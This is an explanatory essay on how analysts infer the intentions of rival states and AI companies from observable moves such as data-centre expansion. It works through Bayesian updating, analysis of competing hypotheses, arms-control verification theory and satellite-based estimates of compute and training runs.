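# Inferring Rivals' Intentions From Observed Moves When AI Verification Is Limited

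## What it means to infer a rival's plan, and why AI is hard to check

Inferring a rival's intentions means working out what another government or company is trying to achieve from its observable actions and statements. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly by looking at weapons, crises and wars. It now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where states and companies compete closely and reveal little to each other about their data centres, models or reasons for acting.

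Suppose that satellite images and planning documents suggest that a company in a rival country is doubling the power supply of a data centre, from 200 to 400 megawatts. The company says the extra power is for commercial use, and an analyst has to tell her minister whether to believe it. She can be fairly sure about the increase in power, but she has only the company's word for how it will be used. The same chips could answer customers' questions, train a much larger model or sort intercepted messages for an army, or do all three in the same week.

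### Capability, intention and plan

The analyst's question has several parts that need different evidence. Capability is what an actor or its AI system can do, whatever the actor wants. Intention is what the actor aims to bring about. A plan is a settled course of action that the actor adopted in advance to serve an intention. The doubled power supply raises the company's capability. The company may intend to overtake its competitors but have no plan for the site. Perhaps it took the electricity because a competitor was about to. That would be an improvised action, which is a move made without a settled plan, whether under pressure, by accident or by one part of an organisation.

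Knowing exactly what a rival can do may not reveal what it intends to do. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. On the account it cites, President Kennedy's central problem was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and he could not have learned this from a better count of the missiles in Cuba. The essay also warns that people readily assume an intention where none exists.

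*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of how governments judged their adversaries, sorts perceived political intentions into three kinds by their attitude to the existing order. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence. A status quo state wants to keep its current position. An opportunistic state would like a better position but does not actively seek one. It may have contingent plans for seizing a chance, but it holds back while the likely losses look high. Analysts may struggle to identify an opportunistic state, because until a chance comes, its data centres may look just like those of a status quo state. Yarhi-Milo also distinguishes intentions from motives, which are a state's reasons for wanting change or continuity. A government might want an AI lead out of fear or ambition, and the building site would look the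 same either way.

Some theorists infer a state's intentions from its capabilities, a view Yarhi-Milo calls the capabilities thesis. They argue that a large change in a state's armaments gives credible information about its ability to fight, and so about its intention to fight. The inference is strongest when the equipment has few other uses, so it is weak for a data centre, which has many.

Intent attribution means judging what an actor meant by an action, which is a separate job from finding out who did it. When an intruder breaks into an AI developer's network, investigators may spend months identifying the culprit and still not know whether it wanted trade secrets, was preparing sabotage or had lost control of one of its own teams. In the data-centre case, the analyst can easily identify the company because its name is on the building, and nearly all the difficulty lies in judging what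 the company intends.

### Who makes these judgements

Anyone who deals with a rival makes inferences about its plans. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) starts from the point that to decide how to behave, an actor must predict how others will act, and so must form an image of them and their intentions that may be wrong.

Intelligence services infer rivals' plans professionally. In *Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe the work of the National Indications Center, an American body that watched for signs of an attack by the Sino-Soviet bloc. They distinguish tactical warning, which relies on mechanical detection devices and comes only once an attack is in motion, from strategic warning, which comes earlier and rests on estimates of the enemy's intentions as well as its actions. Judgements about AI programmes mostly resemble strategic warning, because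 the analyst looking at the data centre is trying to say something useful from material that is hard to count, long before anyone can observe the centre being put to hostile use.

Ministers and officials use those assessments, but they also form their own. Yarhi-Milo compared political leaders with intelligence organisations in three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, the same views in Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Intelligence organisations tended to rely on the adversary's military inventory, which they had long practice in measuring. Political leaders relied on their own theories and expectations, and on vivid information such as the impression an opponent made in a meeting. So a minister who has dined with the rival company's chief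 executive may disagree with an analyst who has counted its transformers, even if neither has missed a document. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which group judged correctly, so her findings are no reason to prefer the analyst's view.

AI developers watch each other too. A company that sees a competitor buying chips in bulk, or going quiet about a model, has to guess whether a release is coming and decide whether to hurry its own. A bad guess can hurt safety as well as sales. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries an incentive to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already doing so.

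### Signals and indices

Observers sort evidence by how far the rival could have staged it for them to see. Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) supplied the terms "signals" and "indices" for this. In Jack Snyder's summary in *Robert Jervis* (2000), signals of an actor's intentions can take little effort to send, while indices are evidence of its likely behaviour that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is.

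The company's statement that the new power is for commercial use is a signal, meant to influence what others believe about the company. A company with a secret military contract could say the same thing just as easily, which makes this particular signal cheap talk. The electricity the site actually draws is an index, because an operator cannot run 400 megawatts of chips on a much smaller supply. Few observers would doubt a reading of the site's power use if they could get one.

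The electricity, though, indicates only scale. Good indices of purpose are much harder to find, and their value depends on the observer's theory of what reveals purpose. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. Officials will treat unrest as an index of aggression, and one the rival is unlikely to stage, only if they believe that governments start wars to distract their citizens. Similarly, an AI analyst who thinks that military programmes are always in remote places will treat a remote data centre as a sign of military purpose, when the company may only have wanted cheap land.

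Indices can also become unreliable, because a rival that knows which ones its observers trust has a reason to tamper with them. Snyder notes that Jervis studied the manipulation of indices as well as their use. Snyder treats signals and indices as forerunners of what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, but the terms match only loosely. A costly signal, one that an insincere sender would find too burdensome to send, is still intended for an audience, while an index need not be.

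### The security dilemma

Even an analyst who reads the evidence well may face a rival that is arming out of fear. Jervis's 1978 article on cooperation, as Snyder summarizes it, defines the security dilemma as a situation in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. States that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race or a war because each sees the other's precautions as preparations to attack.

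Country A might double the size of a data centre because it fears falling behind in AI. Country B sees A's capability grow, cannot confirm that the purpose is commercial, and starts building a larger site. A then treats that site as evidence that B was racing all along. Biases that Jervis identified make this worse. People overestimate how much an opponent intended the harm it causes them, and underestimate how much it was reacting to their own earlier actions.

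A large part of Jervis's argument was that the dilemma is not equally severe everywhere. It is worse when attacking is easier than defending. When defending is easier, both sides can become safer at once, especially if observers can tell defensive equipment from offensive. AI makes that distinction difficult, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack overall. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power.

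Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were imaginary. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that equals people across most valuable tasks), when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She would shorten that period by moving faster and more openly, whereas Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger. Their disagreement is partly about whether competitors in a hurry would become more open, and the security dilemma gives reason to doubt that they would.

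### Why AI is hard to check

The obvious alternative to inferring a rival's plan is verification, which means checking the rival's declaration by means that don't rely on trusting the rival. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines why states have managed this for some technologies but not others. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so that fact alone explains little, and the paper focuses instead on two properties.

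Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on physical features, whether the two kinds of development follow separate paths, how each side deploys the technology, and how fast a civilian asset converts into a military one. Integration is how widely the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look closely, and if integration is high, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

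Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors need to get inside. But nuclear work is niche and kept apart from most other military and industrial activity, so a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

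Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. A net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a device for catching satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify. Inspections might have helped, but the administration judged that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". In their data set of 24 technologies, they found that agreements failed for almost every one in this zone.

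They expect AI to end up there too. They base this forecast on the history of weapons, and AI is more an ingredient of weapons than a weapon itself, but data centres fit the description uncomfortably well. Civilian and military work can run on the same chips and often on the same models. Any sign of the final use is likely to be in the code, which an observer outside the facility can't read. Switching between the two uses can be as quick as giving the machines a different job.

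Trained AI models are harder to count than ships or reactors because a model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can copy it to another site while the original stays in place. An inspector who finds one declared model therefore can't tell from it whether there is a second copy elsewhere.

Much progress also happens without construction. Better training methods, cleaner data or a cleverer way of using a finished model can raise capability on the chips a company already owns, without necessarily increasing its electricity use. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, may not be visible from outside either. Analysts still watch data centres because the largest training runs need many chips and a lot of power.

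An inspector who could establish what the doubled data centre was being used for might also learn how the company trains its models, who its customers are and where the site is easiest to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. They trace it through three episodes that make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

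Their model shows how much depends on detection. State B may arm in secret while state A watches. In each round, arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ; if it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides a surplus S, the cost of the arms race or war that they avoid, and A can offer B up to that much for complying. G is what B would gain by being armed, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discounting of later rounds, a deal without inspections can hold only if

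[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

In an example with invented figures, the chance of success per round is 10%, the cost is 1, the gain is 60 and the surplus is 20. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is then 5. If A's satellites and spies catch a failed attempt 5% of the time, the left side is 0.145 × 20, or 2.9, and B does better by cheating. If they catch it 25% of the time, the left side is 6.5 and the deal can hold. The break-even detection rate is about 17%.

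Inspections are meant to raise τ past such a point. In the model, however, opening up can also weaken B and strengthen A in any later conflict, and A may then prefer to break the deal and use the advantage. If that effect is strong enough, no level of openness is acceptable to both sides. AI looks likely to have both problems, since violations are hard to detect from outside and inspections could reveal information that a rival can exploit. Researchers have proposed verification methods meant to ease this tension between detection and disclosure.

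Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, and other governments were never reassured that its programmes had ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Similarly, a company that turns inspectors away from its data centre may be concealing a military project or protecting its customers and methods, and an analyst can't easily tell which from the refusal alone.

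Without an inspection, an insider or a successful spy, her view of the site and of the company behind it is roughly this:

| | Can see | Can estimate | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data centre** | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Power use and number of chips | Which jobs the chips run, and for whom |
| **Training** | What the developer publishes | The most training compute (total arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) the site could supply | Methods, data, abandoned runs |
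| **Models** | Public releases | How released models compare with rivals' | Unreleased models, internal deployment, hidden copies |
| **Purpose** | Public statements, published contracts | Whether the stated use fits the size and timing | Private orders and aims, and whether a plan exists |

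## Listing the possible plans and weighing the evidence

The analyst can't see what the chips in the doubled data centre are doing. To work out which explanations best fit what she can see, she lists the possible ones and gives each a probability. When she observes something new, she asks how probable it would be under each explanation and revises the probabilities to match. The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities are hard to choose, and people who have watched the same rival for years may choose very different ones.

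### From hypotheses to probabilities

Her list has three hypotheses. The company may be trying to gain a lead that competitors could not close, perhaps with its government's support. It may want ordinary commercial growth. Or it may have no settled plan for the site and have secured the electricity because a competitor was about to. Every such list should include the third hypothesis, because an analyst who leaves it out will overestimate the probability that the rival is following a plan.

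The hypotheses also must not overlap, or their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. For example, a company might want both customers and a decisive lead. An analyst could classify it by the aim it would put first if the two conflicted.

The prior probability of a hypothesis is how likely it seemed before the new evidence arrived. An analyst can reasonably estimate it from similar cases, such as how often companies that expanded their data centres turned out to be serving customers, and then adjust for anything she knows about this company.

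Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability theory for revising beliefs, then tells her how far to move. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E, its odds form is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

where P(H₁ | E) means the probability of H₁ given E. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. So the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With three hypotheses, she multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the total of all three.

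The figures in this example are all invented. After the site's power doubles, the company moves the work done there to a closed military facility.

| | Bid for a decisive lead | Commercial growth | No settled plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior probability** | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **How probable is the doubled power?** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after the doubling** | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
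| **How probable is the move?** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after the move** | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

For the first update, the products are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.12, which total 0.72. Dividing 0.18 by 0.72 gives 0.25. The second update repeats the calculation, starting from the new probabilities.

The doubling raises the probability of a bid for a decisive lead by only five percentage points, even though it is the more conspicuous of the two events, with new power lines visible in satellite photographs. A growing commercial company would probably want the extra 200 megawatts too, so the likelihood ratio between the first two hypotheses is only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3.

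The move has a likelihood ratio of 10. A company seeking a decisive lead would make it only half the time, so it is less typical of that plan than the doubling is. But it is much stronger evidence for the plan, because a commercial company would make it only one time in 20.

She should therefore give the 0.05 figure more attention than any photograph. Companies in that country may often rent space on military land because it is cheap and well guarded. If a commercial company would make the move 20% of the time rather than 5%, the final probability of a bid for a decisive lead drops from 0.73 to 0.48.

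The absence of a move can also be evidence. If she watches for a move after the doubling and can be confident that there was none, the probabilities of seeing no move under the three plans are 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9. The probability of a bid for a decisive lead then falls from 0.25 to 0.15. She can make this update only if she would have noticed a move, and she probably would not notice a file of model weights being moved.

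### Counting one fact twice

Suppose two newspapers report the move to the military site, both relying on the same official briefing. An analyst who treats the reports as separate evidence will multiply by 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1 a second time. Her probability of a bid for a decisive lead will rise from 0.73 to 0.95, although she has learned nothing new. Once one newspaper had the story, the other would probably have printed it whatever the company was planning. The second report has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it should leave her probabilities about where they were.

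The figures in the table describe the move itself, so they apply in full only if she is certain that it happened. Suppose a source reports a move 90% of the time when there has been one and 10% of the time when there has not. The probability of a report is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 under a bid for a decisive lead, and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 under commercial growth. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3.6, and one report raises the probability of a bid from 0.25 to 0.53. A second report from a separate source would increase the ratio, but no number of reports could take it above 10.

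A second report from an independent, equally reliable source raises the probability to 0.70. Further reports can bring it closer to 0.73 but never higher, because they can only confirm that the move took place. To get above 0.73, she needs a different fact, such as an army contract for the site's output.

Different facts can also overlap as evidence. A large chip order, a hiring drive and a new substation may all follow from one decision to expand. Once an analyst knows about the expansion, the chip order and the hiring add little. For each new item, she should ask how probable it is under each hypothesis, given everything already on her list.

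### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services have their own version of this exercise, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which doesn't require numerical probabilities. Richards Heuer described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He presents it as a way to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and then collecting support for it.

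The method has eight steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses, then lists the evidence and arguments for and against each. She makes a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works along each row, checking whether the item fits each hypothesis. Next she refines the matrix, dropping items that fit every hypothesis equally well. She then reaches a tentative conclusion, mainly by trying to disprove hypotheses, and usually favors the one with the least evidence against it. She checks how much this conclusion depends on a few items that might be mistaken or planted. She reports how likely each hypothesis is, and finally names future events that would change her mind.

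In the data-centre case, she would probably drop the doubled power as evidence at the fourth step, since all three hypotheses predict it fairly well. Using the likelihood ratios would lead her to roughly the same choice. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, also tells analysts to state their assumptions about a foreign country's interests and how things are usually done there, and to test whether different assumptions would change the conclusion. The question about renting military land is one such test.

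There was little proof that the method worked when the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Nearly two decades later, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) said that nobody had yet rigorously tested such methods, although intelligence organisations were advising analysts to use them.

In their own experiment, the researchers randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. The ACH group had recently received training in the method. Both groups then judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from the same evidence, in a task with a known correct answer. The ACH group's judgements were marginally less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more, for example by giving exclusive hypotheses probabilities that did not add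 up to 100%.

A marginal difference among fifty people is weak evidence that ACH does harm, but there was no sign in the experiment that it helped. Mandel and his co-authors later cut the average error by more than half by adjusting the analysts' probabilities to make them coherent and then averaging them across analysts.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same fifty analysts had used the information. Those in the ACH group were less likely to use relevant base rates, which are the frequencies that should inform a prior. According to the paper, ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the priors are far from equal.

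In the data-centre example, the move to a military site counts against both commercial growth and no settled plan. An analyst who looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it will therefore choose the bid for a decisive lead, whatever the priors are. But suppose such bids are rare, and the priors are 0.02 for a bid for a decisive lead, 0.78 for commercial growth and 0.20 for no settled plan. After both observations, Bayes' rule gives the bid a probability of only 19%, and commercial growth is still the most likely explanation at 57%.

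The 2018 task supplied numerical evidence that everyone could assume to be accurate, so it may have suited arithmetic better than intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed this by giving participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, with information of varying credibility. The ACH group still did no better on coherence than a group using no particular technique. The paper also cites a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (the habit of interpreting evidence as support for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

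*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) also notes that working through the matrix one row at a time discourages analysts from asking whether the rows depend on each other. If the two newspapers reported the same briefing, it would fill two rows and count twice against commercial growth.

These experiments undercut the claim that ACH reliably corrects bias, although none of them tested long-running judgements about a real rival, for which the correct answer may never become known. The matrix may still be worth keeping as a record. Heuer recommends it for controversial questions partly because it leaves an audit trail, and a minister who disputes the analyst's conclusion can at least find the row where they disagree. An analyst who uses it should add the priors herself, merge rows that share a source, ask some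 colleagues for their own estimates, and then average the results.

### Leaders and intelligence services attend to different things

The minister and the analyst may disagree about which rows belong in the matrix. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the book-length version of her study of the Carter, Reagan and pre-war British cases, provides the fullest evidence on this. It contrasts leaders with intelligence services and also documents how often leaders within one government disagreed about what the same indicator meant.

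In early 1978, Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia against Somalia. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that Soviet leaders might be responding to an apparent opportunity or might be following a wider strategic design. These two explanations are close to "no settled plan" and "bid for a decisive lead". Brzezinski also drew up a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. Yarhi-Milo notes that the table did not include Soviet military capabilities.

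By early 1979 Brzezinski was convinced that the Soviets were following a grand design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance still thought they were acting opportunistically. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December persuaded Carter of Brzezinski's view. Carter took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an aberration and did not change his mind.

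The American intelligence agencies also disagreed among themselves, but about weapons. According to a 1978 estimate, assertive Soviet behaviour would last as long as Moscow saw its own strength rising and the West's declining. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union militarily stronger also thought it more aggressive. Their joint estimates hardly mentioned the interventions that Brzezinski and Vance were arguing over. According to Global Policy's *Book Review* of *Knowing the Adversary*, this mismatch led administration officials to disregard intelligence analysis as politically useless.

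Some of these disagreements can persist even when everyone reasons carefully. Two officials might accept every likelihood in the data-centre table but start from different priors. The first assigns 5% to a bid for a decisive lead, 75% to commercial growth and 20% to no settled plan. The second assigns them 50%, 30% and 20%. After both observations, the first official puts the bid at 37% and the second at 91%. Both updated correctly, so showing them the photographs again will not resolve their disagreement. They need to discuss where their priors came from.

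The judgment of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, is harder to defend. In 1987 and 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles and announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, gradually concluded that Soviet aims had changed. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that neither act meant the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. In effect, he gave both acts a likelihood ratio of about one, as if an aggressive Soviet Union would have been as likely to take them as one whose aims had changed. Someone can hold that view consistently, but should be able to name an act that would count as evidence of a change.

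Reagan's reasoning was less rigorous than the outcome suggests. He relied on the withdrawal and Gorbachev's domestic reforms, but also on his liking for Gorbachev after four summits. Neville Chamberlain had similarly relied on Hitler's private assurances. A friendly meeting is memorable, but its likelihood ratio may be small because a rival with hostile plans also has good reason to be charming.

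Counting weapons did not prevent misjudgments either. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. In the 1980s, American intelligence overstated Soviet hostility, partly because it overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending. Yarhi-Milo also found that analysts reasoned in a circle. They estimated future Soviet capabilities from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from those capabilities. An analyst studying AI companies would repeat the error if she assumed that a company was racing, used that assumption to estimate its hidden chips, and then cited the chips as evidence of a race.

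The main objection to applying the study widely is its narrow range of cases. Yarhi-Milo concedes that all three involve a Western democracy judging a non-democratic rival, because comparable records from the other side were inadequate. The study therefore can't show how Chinese officials read American AI companies, or how companies read each other. The British case is also weaker evidence about intelligence services, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the chiefs of staff seldom discussed German intentions. So most of the evidence for a contrast between leaders and intelligence services comes from one country watching one adversary over about a decade.

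Sebastian Rosato makes a broader objection to inferring intentions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. On this view, it hardly matters whether a minister looks at summits or an analyst looks at missiles. Scholars of this school hold that great powers can't be nearly certain of each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. Four scholars, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, disputed Rosato's argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser had earlier argued that a military build-up can change an adversary's beliefs about the arming state's motives.

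Rosato's argument is strongest against anyone who claims to know a rival's plan. In the data-centre example, even a likelihood ratio of 10 leaves a 27% chance that the company is not bidding for a decisive lead, and the ratio was a guess. But that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst, which would mean treating a bid for a decisive lead as certain from the start, when its probability was 25% before the move and 73% after. A minister could reasonably respond differently to those two figures, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

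## Reading training runs and data centres

The doubled power supply barely changed the analyst's probabilities, but it is still worth studying because she can estimate the size of the site better than almost anything else about the company. From the power supply she can estimate how many chips the site holds, and from the chips how large a training run it could support. Someone can check the errors in these estimates. She may then guess, without measuring anything, which model the company is training and why.

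### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes estimates of this kind for data centres around the world. According to its *Methodology*, researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use.

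At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Other sites are harder to estimate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, though it tuned and checked the cooling model on some of the same data. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

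Using several kinds of evidence can reduce the error. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Estimates based on substations, gas turbines and cooling units rest on separate physical facts, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement between two newspapers repeating one briefing. Permits also help, but they record what a company planned when it applied, and plans can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

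Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts in operation. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and Abilene about 824. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't easily find out why the rankings differ.

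The analyst's 400-megawatt site is large but far below the record. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a company could double one site just to keep up with its competitors.

To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, she first subtracts the electricity used for cooling and lighting. Epoch AI's default for companies other than the largest cloud providers leaves about 286 of the 400 megawatts for the computers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.45 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network, so the site could hold about 197,000 of them.

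But she may not know which chips the company bought. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building, shows how much that matters. In June 2025 the researchers judged the first building operational because it was complete and its spinning fans had left coloured traces in a satellite image. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but a crane still over another. By May the second building's fans were also moving, and cars were parked outside. In August they estimated the whole site's power at 170 megawatts.

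They converted this into about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's peak speed. The conversion relied on weaker evidence than the fans, including an assumption that the chips were Huawei's own Ascend models and a report that server racks in that area were about 76% full.

Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only 7% of its computing capacity. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Horinger and roughly 1,200 for Colossus 2. At those rates, the analyst's 286 megawatts could power anywhere from 140,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents.

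Smuggling makes the chip type harder to guess in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provide some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

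A site missing from Epoch AI's database may still exist. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### From chips to training compute

The largest training run the site could support depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

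Suppose the site has 200,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company runs them all for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Uncertainty about chip type and utilisation widens the estimate to between 0.65 × 10²⁷ and 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The analyst's site could have exceeded that in 90 days with its original 200 megawatts. A company could therefore have done a record-breaking run without the extra power, which is one more reason to treat the doubling as weak evidence of such a plan.

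These figures hold only if every chip works on the same run for three months. If the company used a tenth of the chips for one month, the run would be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times smaller, and the photographs would look the same. An analyst can estimate the site's capacity within a rough margin of error, but can only assume how much of it goes to one model.

Continuously monitoring a data centre's electricity use might not reveal what its chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inferring this from power consumption is probably difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They also expect that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run across several data centres. A rival might then carry out a large run without a large site, especially if an agreement had banned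 large runs. For these reasons, they would focus on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

An analyst who knows the design of a model can estimate its training compute without knowing anything about the building. The usual formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

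DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, published the necessary figures in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

According to the same report, this main stage of training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The H800 has the same computing speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. Running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the training used about 17% of the theoretical maximum.

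That is well below the usual 30–50%, partly because DeepSeek did only some of the arithmetic in the fast 8-bit format. Measured against the chip's 16-bit speed, which is half as high, utilisation was about 35%. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours exactly but assumed the usual utilisation at 8-bit speed would have estimated between 5.7 and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the actual figure. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about utilisation.

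Comparing the two methods also tests the company's claims. If DeepSeek had claimed only 400,000 GPU-hours, utilisation would have been about 115%, which is impossible. The figures it actually reported pass this test but could still be false. Outsiders can check the 37 billion parameters because DeepSeek published the model's weights, but they have to rely on the company for the token count and GPU-hours.

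Developers of closed models rarely disclose enough detail for either method. When they don't, Epoch AI labels its estimate "confident" if it might be off by up to a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. It labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 "speculative" because the figure rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, by comparing it with models whose training compute it knows. It estimated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus this way at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it marks as low-precision. An analyst can't use such an estimate as independent evidence of the model's capability, because it was derived from the model's test scores.

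The public record is even thinner for 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September, so Epoch AI had no higher compute estimate for any closed model released that year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index that month, but Epoch AI's summary of its key findings did not include the model's training compute.

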